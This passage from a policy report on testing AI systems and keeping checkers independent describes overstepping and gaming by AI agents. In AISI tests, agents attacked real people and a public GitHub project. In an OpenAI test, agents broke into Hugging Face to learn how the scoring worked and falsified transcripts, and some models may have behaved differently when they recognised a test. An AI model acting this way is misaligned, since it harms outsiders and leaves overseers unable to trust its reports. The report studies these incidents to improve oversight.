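The overall 8.2% is not the rate for any one model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 in 100 of the 122 runs, the total would probably have been about twice as high, even if every model had behaved the same way. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 28%.

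The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The runs covered two networks, and some had the faulty instructions. The calculation treats the runs as repeated tosses of one coin, so each interval is only a guide to how much chance alone could have changed the result.

The planned follow-up shows how much the rate depends on where a test begins. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios, each starting with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and 0% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. When Anthropic replayed the original incident from shortly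 before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, against 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The 21%, 60% and 83% rates are all for the same model. They differ because they count different things and start at different moments, so a rate means little unless the tester also publishes the starting point. The four models with rates of 1% or below were all tested on the same 100 scenarios, and extra runs of those scenarios are weak evidence of how the models would behave in 100 new ones.

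### Giving the system a fair chance

Testers checking what a model can do should try hard to elicit the behaviour, because attackers will. AISI therefore allowed open internet access and switched off the providers' filters. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes such tests from tests of whether a model will actually misbehave. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but finding out whether it usually does takes many runs under realistic conditions. For the chatbot, this means testing the live product with its normal filters.

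More reasoning doesn't always make an AI system more accurate. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found that it lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. A tester should try several reasoning settings on practice questions, then choose one and keep it for the test. She should also check whether anything other than ability limited the results. In AISI's follow-up, Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could use, so its 8% result might have been higher in longer runs.

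Testers who remove a model's filters have to protect people outside the test. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The chatbot test is much safer, but the unit should still run it on a separate copy so that invented claimants don't end up in real case files.

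### Grading the answers

A simple program can grade most of the answers about appeal deadlines by comparing dates. A caseworker or another AI model has to judge vaguer answers, such as "you usually have about a month".

AI graders are fast and cheap, but their mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an AI grader wrongly flags 1% of correct answers and misses a fifth of the wrong ones. If 15 of the chatbot's 3,000 answers are wrong, the grader will flag 12 of them and about 30 correct ones. The apparent error rate is then 1.4%, so the chatbot fails the 1% threshold even though its true error rate is 0.5%. A caseworker can correct this by reading the 42 flagged answers, which takes an hour or two. Finding the wrong answers the grader missed is harder. If she reads 300 of the unflagged answers and finds no errors, up to 1% of the unflagged answers could still be wrong. The unit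 should therefore use exact matching instead of an AI grader wherever it can.

Raw agreement between a grader and an expert can also mislead. Two graders who each flagged 2% of answers at random would agree 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by scoring perfect agreement as 1 and the agreement expected by chance as 0. When Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts judge whether AI answers about the news were neutral, the experts reached an alpha of 0.72. Their AI grader scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, but that score was an F1, which combines the share of problems a grader catches with the share of its flags that are right. The two scores therefore can't be compared to establish that the AI grader matched the experts. Forum AI also keeps its questions secret so that companies can't train for them, which makes its results harder for outsiders to repeat.

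A grader from the provider under test brings a further risk. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude about 25% higher, though they thought their data too thin to establish a bias. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models trained to recognise their own text better also favoured it more. Those models are long obsolete, so a tester should measure the effect in the grader she plans to use:

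1. Collect answers to the same questions from model A and from a rival, model B, and remove anything that identifies them.
2. Have experts grade both sets without seeing any software's grades.
3. Have a model from A's provider grade them, and then a model from another company.
4. Compare each grader's departures from the experts on A's answers with its departures on B's.

Suppose the experts pass 90% of both sets, while the grader from A's provider passes 95% of A's answers and 91% of B's, a gap of four percentage points in A's favour. Chance could plausibly produce that gap with 200 answers from each model, but probably not with 1,000 from each.

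Testers should also read a sample of the agents' full logs. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, which would not show in a final score.

### A second reader, the provider's reply and publication

The unit should give another institution the logs, the grading guidance and a few hundred answers without their grades. These should include every answer the unit marked wrong, because a random sample of 300 would contain only one or two of them. If the two sides disagree, they should settle the wording of the guidance and regrade everything, including the answers whose grades already suited them.

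In AISI's case, a few researchers from the institute and Anthropic read the unredacted transcripts under agreed terms, and both organisations published their analyses on 23 October. Anthropic is not independent when it reviews its own model's failures, but its agreement on nine runs in 43 is some evidence because the number is unwelcome to the company. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an outside review.

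A provider deserves a chance to correct mistakes before publication, and its reply can add information. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's response that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Outsiders could test that claim, and it needs testing because Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, which found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour. The unit might give the chatbot's supplier ten working days to reply, and it should print the reply beside the result.

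The published report should give the threshold, the model version, the settings, the number of runs and the reason for excluding any runs. AISI published its first account a week after discovering the incident and its fuller analysis almost three months later. It told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before going public and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted. When other people may be running the same kind of test, publishing an early account with plain caveats is usually better than waiting for a complete one.

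### Investigating an incident: METR at OpenAI

Some checks begin after an incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible by the permitted route, which was true of an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

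In their six days on OpenAI's premises, the researchers worked on seven agreed questions covering 26 June to 13 July. They received:

- the messages and files from the agents' main message board;
- about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material.

The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind roughly 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded the causes in training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report notes it.

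Any investigator can copy METR's test of whether its data were complete. METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From the results, it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 is enough for this purpose because, if all 100 messages had been traced, the upper limit on the share with missing transcripts would be about 3%, at 95% confidence (by the rule of three).

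It was harder to establish whether the records were true. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out a thorough one that left no visible sign. It also could not rule out that agents had altered messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July.

The researchers could read only a fraction of the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of its agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, and one did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. METR found no deliberate deception but doubts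 it would have noticed any. Running a second model from another company on a few hundred of the same transcripts would have given some measure of the problem, but OpenAI would have had to allow confidential records into a competitor's system.

An investigation like this explains how something happened but is a poor way to estimate how often it happens. Of the established users active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined it. But the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

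According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, while a narrow one can supply basic facts sooner. Under METR's next, longer agreement, Anthropic has given it an initial eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement, to investigate incidents involving Claude models. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff who may share confidential information.

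### What checks cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives a useful benchmark for the price of testing agents. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine sets of tasks, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. The table compares that average with the short chatbot questions and simulated network attacks priced earlier. It shows the cost of enough clean runs to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence:

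| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Short questions at 1.5 cents | Agent tasks at $1.84 | Network attacks at £65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $0.44 | $53 | £1,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $4.50 | $550 | £19,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $45 | $5,500 | £195,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $450 | $55,000 | £1.9 million |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times smaller costs ten times as much. A public body can afford to look for very rare errors in a chatbot, but for long agent tasks it will often have to accept an upper bound of 1% or higher on the failure rate and rely on containment to limit the harm from failures that testing hasn't ruled out.

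Staff time dominates the cost of the chatbot check. The audit unit's £1.5 million budget works out at about £570 per person per working day:

| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Agree the decision, set the threshold and analyse the results | 8 |
| Build and run the test | 10 |
| Choose 3,000 questions and confirm the right answers | 15 |
| Read unclear and flagged answers | 8 |
| Second institution's grading | 5 |
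| Supplier's reply and publication | 6 |
| **Total** | **52** |

That comes to about £30,000, and the model fees would be under £100. Repeating the check next year would be much cheaper, since most of the questions and all of the software could be reused.

METR's investigation had the opposite balance. In six days it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Buying the same amount would take about a fifth of the audit unit's yearly budget.

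### What a check cannot show

A model's failure at a task does not prove that it lacks the ability. The tester may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time, and somebody else may do better next month. Even a thousand more attempts with the same poor prompt would not settle the question. Testers should therefore report only that the model did not succeed in, for example, 100 attempts with the tools they specify.

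A result also doesn't carry over to the next version. If the supplier updates model A the week after the check, the 3,000 answers describe a product that claimants no longer use. The unit could leave the agency a smaller test of 300 questions to run after every update, with an alarm if five or more answers are wrong. The alarm would go off by chance about 2% of the time if the error rate stayed at 0.5%, and about 95% of the time if the rate rose to 3%. The smaller test would usually miss a rise to 1%, so it can't replace the full check.

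A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and this is the hardest limit to deal with. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned in only 2% of samples that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would stay within its limits). Newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often and attacked far less, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they had become safer or only better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may also not match what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of samples it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

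AISI's researchers recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated while attacking them. A test that finds no bad behaviour deserves less trust if the model seems to have recognised it as a test. Testers can make scenarios more realistic and report how often the reasoning mentions testing, but a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

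Some behaviour appears only in long, ordinary use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour of that earlier model emerged during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review had ended. The institute wants control to rely more on gradual release and live monitoring. At the benefits agency, a caseworker could read 100 real conversations about appeals each month, with personal details removed, for a total of 1,200 a year.

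## Keeping the checkers independent

Suppose the caseworker who reads 100 chatbot conversations a month finds more wrong deadlines than the agency's managers would like. The managers set her workload and decide whether to renew her contract, so she may start to treat doubtful answers as correct even if nobody threatens her. If she does this often enough, the result is capture, meaning that a checker serves the interests of the company or government it should be independent of.

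### How capture happens

| Cause | How it works | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The checker loses income by displeasing whoever pays | One client or donor provides a large share of its income; it also sells the client other services |
| Job moves | Staff go easy on a company that may hire them, or defend work they did there | Testers join the company within months; nobody steps aside from judging a former employer |
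| Reliance on the company's information | The checker sees only what the company selects | Reports repeat the company's figures without testing any of them |
| Shared outlook | Checker and company come to regard the same risks as normal | The same few people advise both; criticism from outside their circle gets no answer |
| Confidentiality terms | A contract stops the checker from reporting a finding, a refusal or a payment | Results appear only when they suit a product launch |
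| Political control | Officials decide who leads the checker and what it may publish | Unexplained dismissals, long vacancies, reports that stop |

Payment can bias a whole industry without anyone buying a particular result. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged the companies. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

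Evidence is mixed on whether officials go easier on firms that might later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that the prospect of private work generally made lawyers at the US stock market regulator tougher, perhaps because winning hard cases advertised their skill. An AI tester also builds a reputation by finding faults. The prospect of a job is probably a greater danger when her manager decides whether to publish those faults.

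A shared outlook is harder to detect because the people affected believe they are using their own judgement. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it supervised banks. Many of its supervisors worked inside the banks. Staff described a habit of deference, and one told him that capture set in within three weeks. AI companies now offer evaluators desks in their offices, so the organisations that send evaluators should rotate them and have colleagues elsewhere review their conclusions.

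Confidentiality can hide the other causes. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model that December and reported a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch later admitted that it should have pressed for more openness. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The version and settings differed, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI misused its access, but readers in December were poorly placed to consider that possibility because they had only just learned who paid.

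### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI, the American testing centre, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its annual funding of $10 million has not risen for three fiscal years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funds at about $15 million, because it could also spend half of a two-year $10 million loan. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

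No act of Congress establishes CAISI, so an administration can redirect it without a congressional vote. The Trump administration first did so in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "Safety" from its name. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISSI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days. In the department's milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department decided to "move in a different direction". MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company had refused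 to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. Having worked at an AI company was evidently acceptable in itself, since Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, remained CAISSI's head of AI safety.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). An official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). But the department's April statement, as quoted by Mitchell, called him simply "the next Director". Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since Fall left.

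In May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company, but the White House had the announcement taken down. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

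A week later, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Hindustan Times reproduced it as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISSI kept testing internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

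The pause has lasted well past the order's first deadlines. By August the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework but had not said publicly what was in it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre was still not publishing its research.

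CAISSI got its present name after Trump ordered the government on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Two weeks after the order, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Lutnick had apparently invited the two men in April to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

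Cairncross left his post later that month. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that his temporary replacement is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. If the October plan is still in effect, CAISSI's senior staff now answer partly to the head of the intelligence services.

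### The case for moving it, and the case against

The administration's security argument has some merit. A report that explains how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, and the NSA knows more than a standards institute about what foreign spies can use. These are reasons to remove passages, but the White House stopped the reports altogether. CAISSI's earlier publications had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised that work, accepted the NSA's role and asked the White House to let CAISSI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

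The other official reason is coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. CAISSI did lack influence there. It seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the June export ban, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. None of the seven officials who reportedly took part in the first discussions about Mythos worked for CAISSI. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

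Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI result, but outsiders have had very few results to examine since June. One published result, from the joint test with AISI, showed the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailing American ones. AISI may have released it, but if the only comparisons published continue to be ones that favor American models, there would be reason to suspect that results are being published selectively.

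CAISSI could solve the coordination problem less drastically by posting an adviser to the White House to explain its results, while the people who produce them stay in NIST. Moving the senior staff there gives the president's advisers earlier knowledge of the findings, but also a say over the careers of the people who write them.

### Bills to put CAISSI into law

Both parties have tried to give the centre a legal basis. In February, four senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The audits could help expose fellows who still have ties to a company.

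House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the much larger Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029. It would also override state laws on developing frontier models, which lost it most Democrats' support.

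Obernolte then put CAISSI into a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House science committee approved it in June, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's $20 million a year is the most a procedural rule allowed. The bill also requires a study of whether CAISSI should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the department of energy, defence or state, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth.

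Obernolte argues that it is unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency. The administration agrees, at least in principle. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Kratsios calls a legal basis for the centre "important", though he wants it to concentrate on technical standards. His support suggests that such a law might not limit White House control. It could keep CAISI in existence under any president but still let the White House choose the director and hold back reports, unless Congress sets rules for both.

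Spending law offers only partial protection. The 2026 funding deal barred agencies from using funds to relocate offices or employees without Congress's approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. But that fiscal year ended on 30 September, and an informal request to report to someone else may not count as a relocation.

### Auditors whom companies choose

Several governments want private auditors to do some of the checking. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of frontier AI developers. California's proposed AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. The register would help customers find out who did an audit and whether anyone had complained about the auditor, but a registered auditor could still depend on one client for most of its income.

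California's SB 813 went further in its original 2025 form. The state attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Licensed bodies would have competed for developers' business, and a developer could have chosen the most lenient one. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's licence, but would first have needed people who could repeat the tests to find out that its certificates were poor.

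The draft Great American AI Act has a federal version of this idea. CAISSI would license and oversee the auditors. Every frontier company would need an auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. If Congress passed the draft as written, the act could also displace audit duties that states such as Illinois impose.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these, because it is voluntary. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes "four layers of controls and audits", including the company's own evaluations, an audit by an external firm and a review by its board. The external auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That test is narrow, since a chatbot designed to keep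 teenagers talking as long as possible could pass it. The Associated Press reports that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, and that the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord.

The accord also lets companies choose and pay their auditors, and nobody has to recheck the auditors' work. Changing similar arrangements in Gujarat made pollution auditors far more honest, and a state that requires audits could make the same changes by law.

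### Who should pay

| Source | Main strength | Main danger | What reduces the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the audited company | Grows with the number of audits | The auditor fears losing the client | Assigned auditors, fixed fees, limits on other business |
| Levy on the industry | Companies pay, but cannot choose the auditor | They bargain over the rate and what they get for it | A rate set by law; no company seats on the body that spends it |
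| Public funding | Can pay for work that no company wants | A government can cut or redirect it | Money for several years at a time |
| Philanthropy | Pays quickly for new and awkward questions | Donors shape the agenda, and several checkers may share one donor | Many donors, with every large gift published |

An auditor is in a weak position when its clients pay it directly. If it has five clients that pay equal fees and fails one, it risks a fifth of its income, while the client can look for another auditor. Anthropic pays Faculty, its embedded evaluator, this way. A contract that Anthropic could not end early would help, but Faculty would still depend on the company for renewal.

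Levies already work in finance. The American accounting board that inspects auditors gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, who cannot withhold it after a bad report. AI companies could afford something similar. The $100 million a year proposed for CAISSI would cost each of the six companies that signed the White House accord about $17 million if they split it equally.

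Companies that fund their regulator may ask for deadlines in return. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees that fund much of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug reviewing, and the agency has accepted deadlines for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency's staff disputed some of the data. AI companies would have an even stronger interest in speed because a model may be out of date within months, so a levy should not come with a promise to finish testing by a launch date.

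Different checkers need different sources of funding. A levy is the best way to pay for routine audits that the law requires. Public money suits tests of dangerous abilities, which may need secret information, and philanthropy suits questions that neither companies nor ministers have thought to ask. A country that uses all three will still have some working checkers if one source ends.

### The objection that weak audits do harm

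Some critics think a poor audit is worse than none, because it gives a company unearned credibility. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. The auditors had examined one use of the product, for people early in their careers, and had relied largely on documents and interviews. A rejected applicant who read the announcement might reasonably have thought that somebody had tested the software used to assess her.

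Legal duties can produce the same effect. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tool, so the city could say that it regulated AI in hiring even though nobody could tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or were not covered by it.

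Defenders reply that imperfect audits are a necessary start. Company accounts were once unreliable too, and auditors improved their methods partly by learning from bad audits. Even a narrow audit creates records that a court or journalist can use later, and without one the public has only the company's word.

The reply works when readers can see that an audit is narrow. HireVue's critics could object because they could read what the auditors covered. The first page of an audit should therefore state what the auditor tested, what it asked for but did not get, and who paid. The critics are right about audits that bring a legal benefit. If a certificate shields a company from lawsuits, as SB 813 first proposed, a weak audit takes away a remedy that injured people already had.

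A weak audit can also displace a stronger check. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing if companies were being encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds ask for private tests to complement government ones, and for CAISSI to have the money and expertise to run its own tests, in a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

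### Working closely with a company

In December 2025 AISI and Google DeepMind signed a research agreement that covers joint publications, regular technical discussions, and shared access to the company's models, data and ideas. The research topics include how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how a chatbot might harm a user's wellbeing even while following instructions.

AISI gains knowledge that it could not get by testing finished products. Closeness has not stopped it from finding faults in other companies' models. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISSI. AISI and Anthropic also worked together on the July cybersecurity incident, and both published results that were bad for Mythos 5. These examples are encouraging, but each company decides which vulnerabilities its documents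 list, and nobody outside can see what AISI chose not to pursue.

Joint research becomes a problem when AISI has to judge its own work. Suppose its researchers help Google design a monitor for a model's reasoning, and AISI later tests whether a Google model is safe to release with that monitor. The researchers will want the monitor to work. For the same reason, American accounting law bars auditors from designing a client's financial information systems.

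AISI should keep its partnership with Google, because testers who don't understand how companies build models will miss faults. But staff outside the partnership should evaluate Google's models, and Google should have no veto over joint papers. AISI should also publish how many serious faults it finds in each company's models and how long each fault takes to become public, so that readers can ask why if Google's faults start taking twice as long as other companies'.

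AISI is also close to its government. Transformer reports that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This gives AISI the influence that CAISI lacks, but it means that a prime minister who disliked a finding could do to AISI most of what the White House has done to CAISI, since no statute protects either body.

### Safeguards, strongest first

1. A statute should establish the checker, state its tasks and require it to report to the legislature. Officials then need a vote to close it or give its work to somebody else. For CAISSI, this would have made it harder to build a rival classified process around it without Congress.

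2. A fixed term of five to seven years, with dismissal only for stated causes, would protect a director in the position of Collin Burns. American courts may not uphold this everywhere in the executive branch. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the head of the consumer finance agency. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, serves fifteen years and only Congress can remove the holder, so a legislature's own audit office may be a safer home for the most sensitive work.

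3. Funding for at least three years at a time lets a checker publish a finding in the spring without worrying about the autumn budget. It does less for a body whose leaders the government can replace at will.

4. A right to publish should set a deadline, perhaps 60 days after a test ends. A named minister could object in writing to particular passages on security grounds, and the report would show how much the minister had removed. Under such a rule the White House could have kept an attack method secret in June, but would have had to let the conclusions out. This right is weaker than the safeguards above because a director who fears dismissal may not use it.

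5. Cooling-off periods should cover moves in both directions. A tester might wait six months before joining a company whose models she has tested, on half pay. For a tester on £110,000 that would cost £27,500. Newcomers should stay out of decisions about a former employer for a year or two. Burns could have handed decisions on Anthropic to a deputy, though for a director that would have been a large part of the job. A longer ban for everyone would shut out many of the few people with the right skills.

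6. Disclosure of interests is cheap and prevents little by itself. In its article on CAISSI, Transformer tells readers that an organisation whose policy director it mentions, Coefficient Giving, is also its main funder. Readers can then make allowances. A checker should publish its donors, clients and research agreements, and its staff's shareholdings in AI companies.

7. Rival checkers cannot stop a government from silencing any one body, which is why they come last. They do make silence less useful. When CAISSI stopped publishing, AISI and METR continued, and people outside the White House could still learn how the newest American models behaved. The rivals need different sources of money and, ideally, different governments.

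## Turning findings into action

Suppose the audit unit asks the chatbot 3,000 questions and finds 45 wrong appeal deadlines, an error rate of 1.5%. Under the rule the agency's director signed before the test, the chatbot stops answering questions about appeals by the next morning and the call centre takes over. Few findings lead to action so directly, because the people who find a fault usually have no authority over the system and have to persuade or compel somebody who does.

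### Six routes

| Route | Works best when | Rough time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report to the provider | The provider can repair the fault and wants to | Days to months | The provider does nothing, and nobody else knows |
| Publication | The provider could lose customers or its reputation | Weeks to years | Readers lose interest before anything changes |
| Regulator's order | A rule covers the fault and the regulator can repeat the test | Days to three years | The regulator lacks staff, or the fault breaks no rule |
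| Court | Someone has suffered harm and can get the records | Two to ten years | The injured person runs out of money |
| Parliament | The law has a gap, or ministers need pressure | Weeks for a hearing, years for a law | Members ask good questions and nothing follows |
| Refusal to buy | The buyer has an alternative | Weeks, or until the contract ends | The supplier knows the buyer cannot leave |

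A private report suits a fault that the provider can repair before anyone exploits it. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* describes how two companies told a committee of British MPs they would respond to a serious fault. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would check it at once and could pause a model's training or release. Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith said the company would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence services presented convincing evidence of danger. Both added that they do not control every copy of their models, because other firms also host them. The promises have no legal force, and each company would decide for itself what counts as convincing.

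Publishing findings puts pressure on companies that have rivals, as it did on the makers of face-classification software. A state body can resist this pressure for much longer. CRIIRAD, for example, waited thirteen years for official acceptance of its fallout measurements. A checker that is barred from publishing, as CAISSI has been since June, cannot apply such pressure.

TikTok dropped its reward scheme within days of a threat from the European Commission, but the Commission's case against X took almost two years. The Commission's new powers over general-purpose AI models will help only if its staff can confirm what outsiders report.

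Parliaments can ask questions quickly, but laws take far longer, even popular ones. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face break-in. Her letter, on the UK Parliament website, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and asked for a reply within two weeks. Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Britain still has no AI regulator, although City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cited a YouGov poll in 2025 in which nearly four in five people supported one.

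A large customer may not need any of these bodies, because it can refuse to renew a contract if another supplier is available. The benefits agency could threaten to do this to its letter-drafting supplier, which it can replace in three weeks. The threat would be much less credible to the consultancy behind the fraud score, which would take fourteen months to replace.

### Volkswagen

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean. American limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, were stricter than European ones, and manufacturers were meeting them in laboratory tests. The ICCT paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. Accounts of the price range from $50,000 to $70,000.

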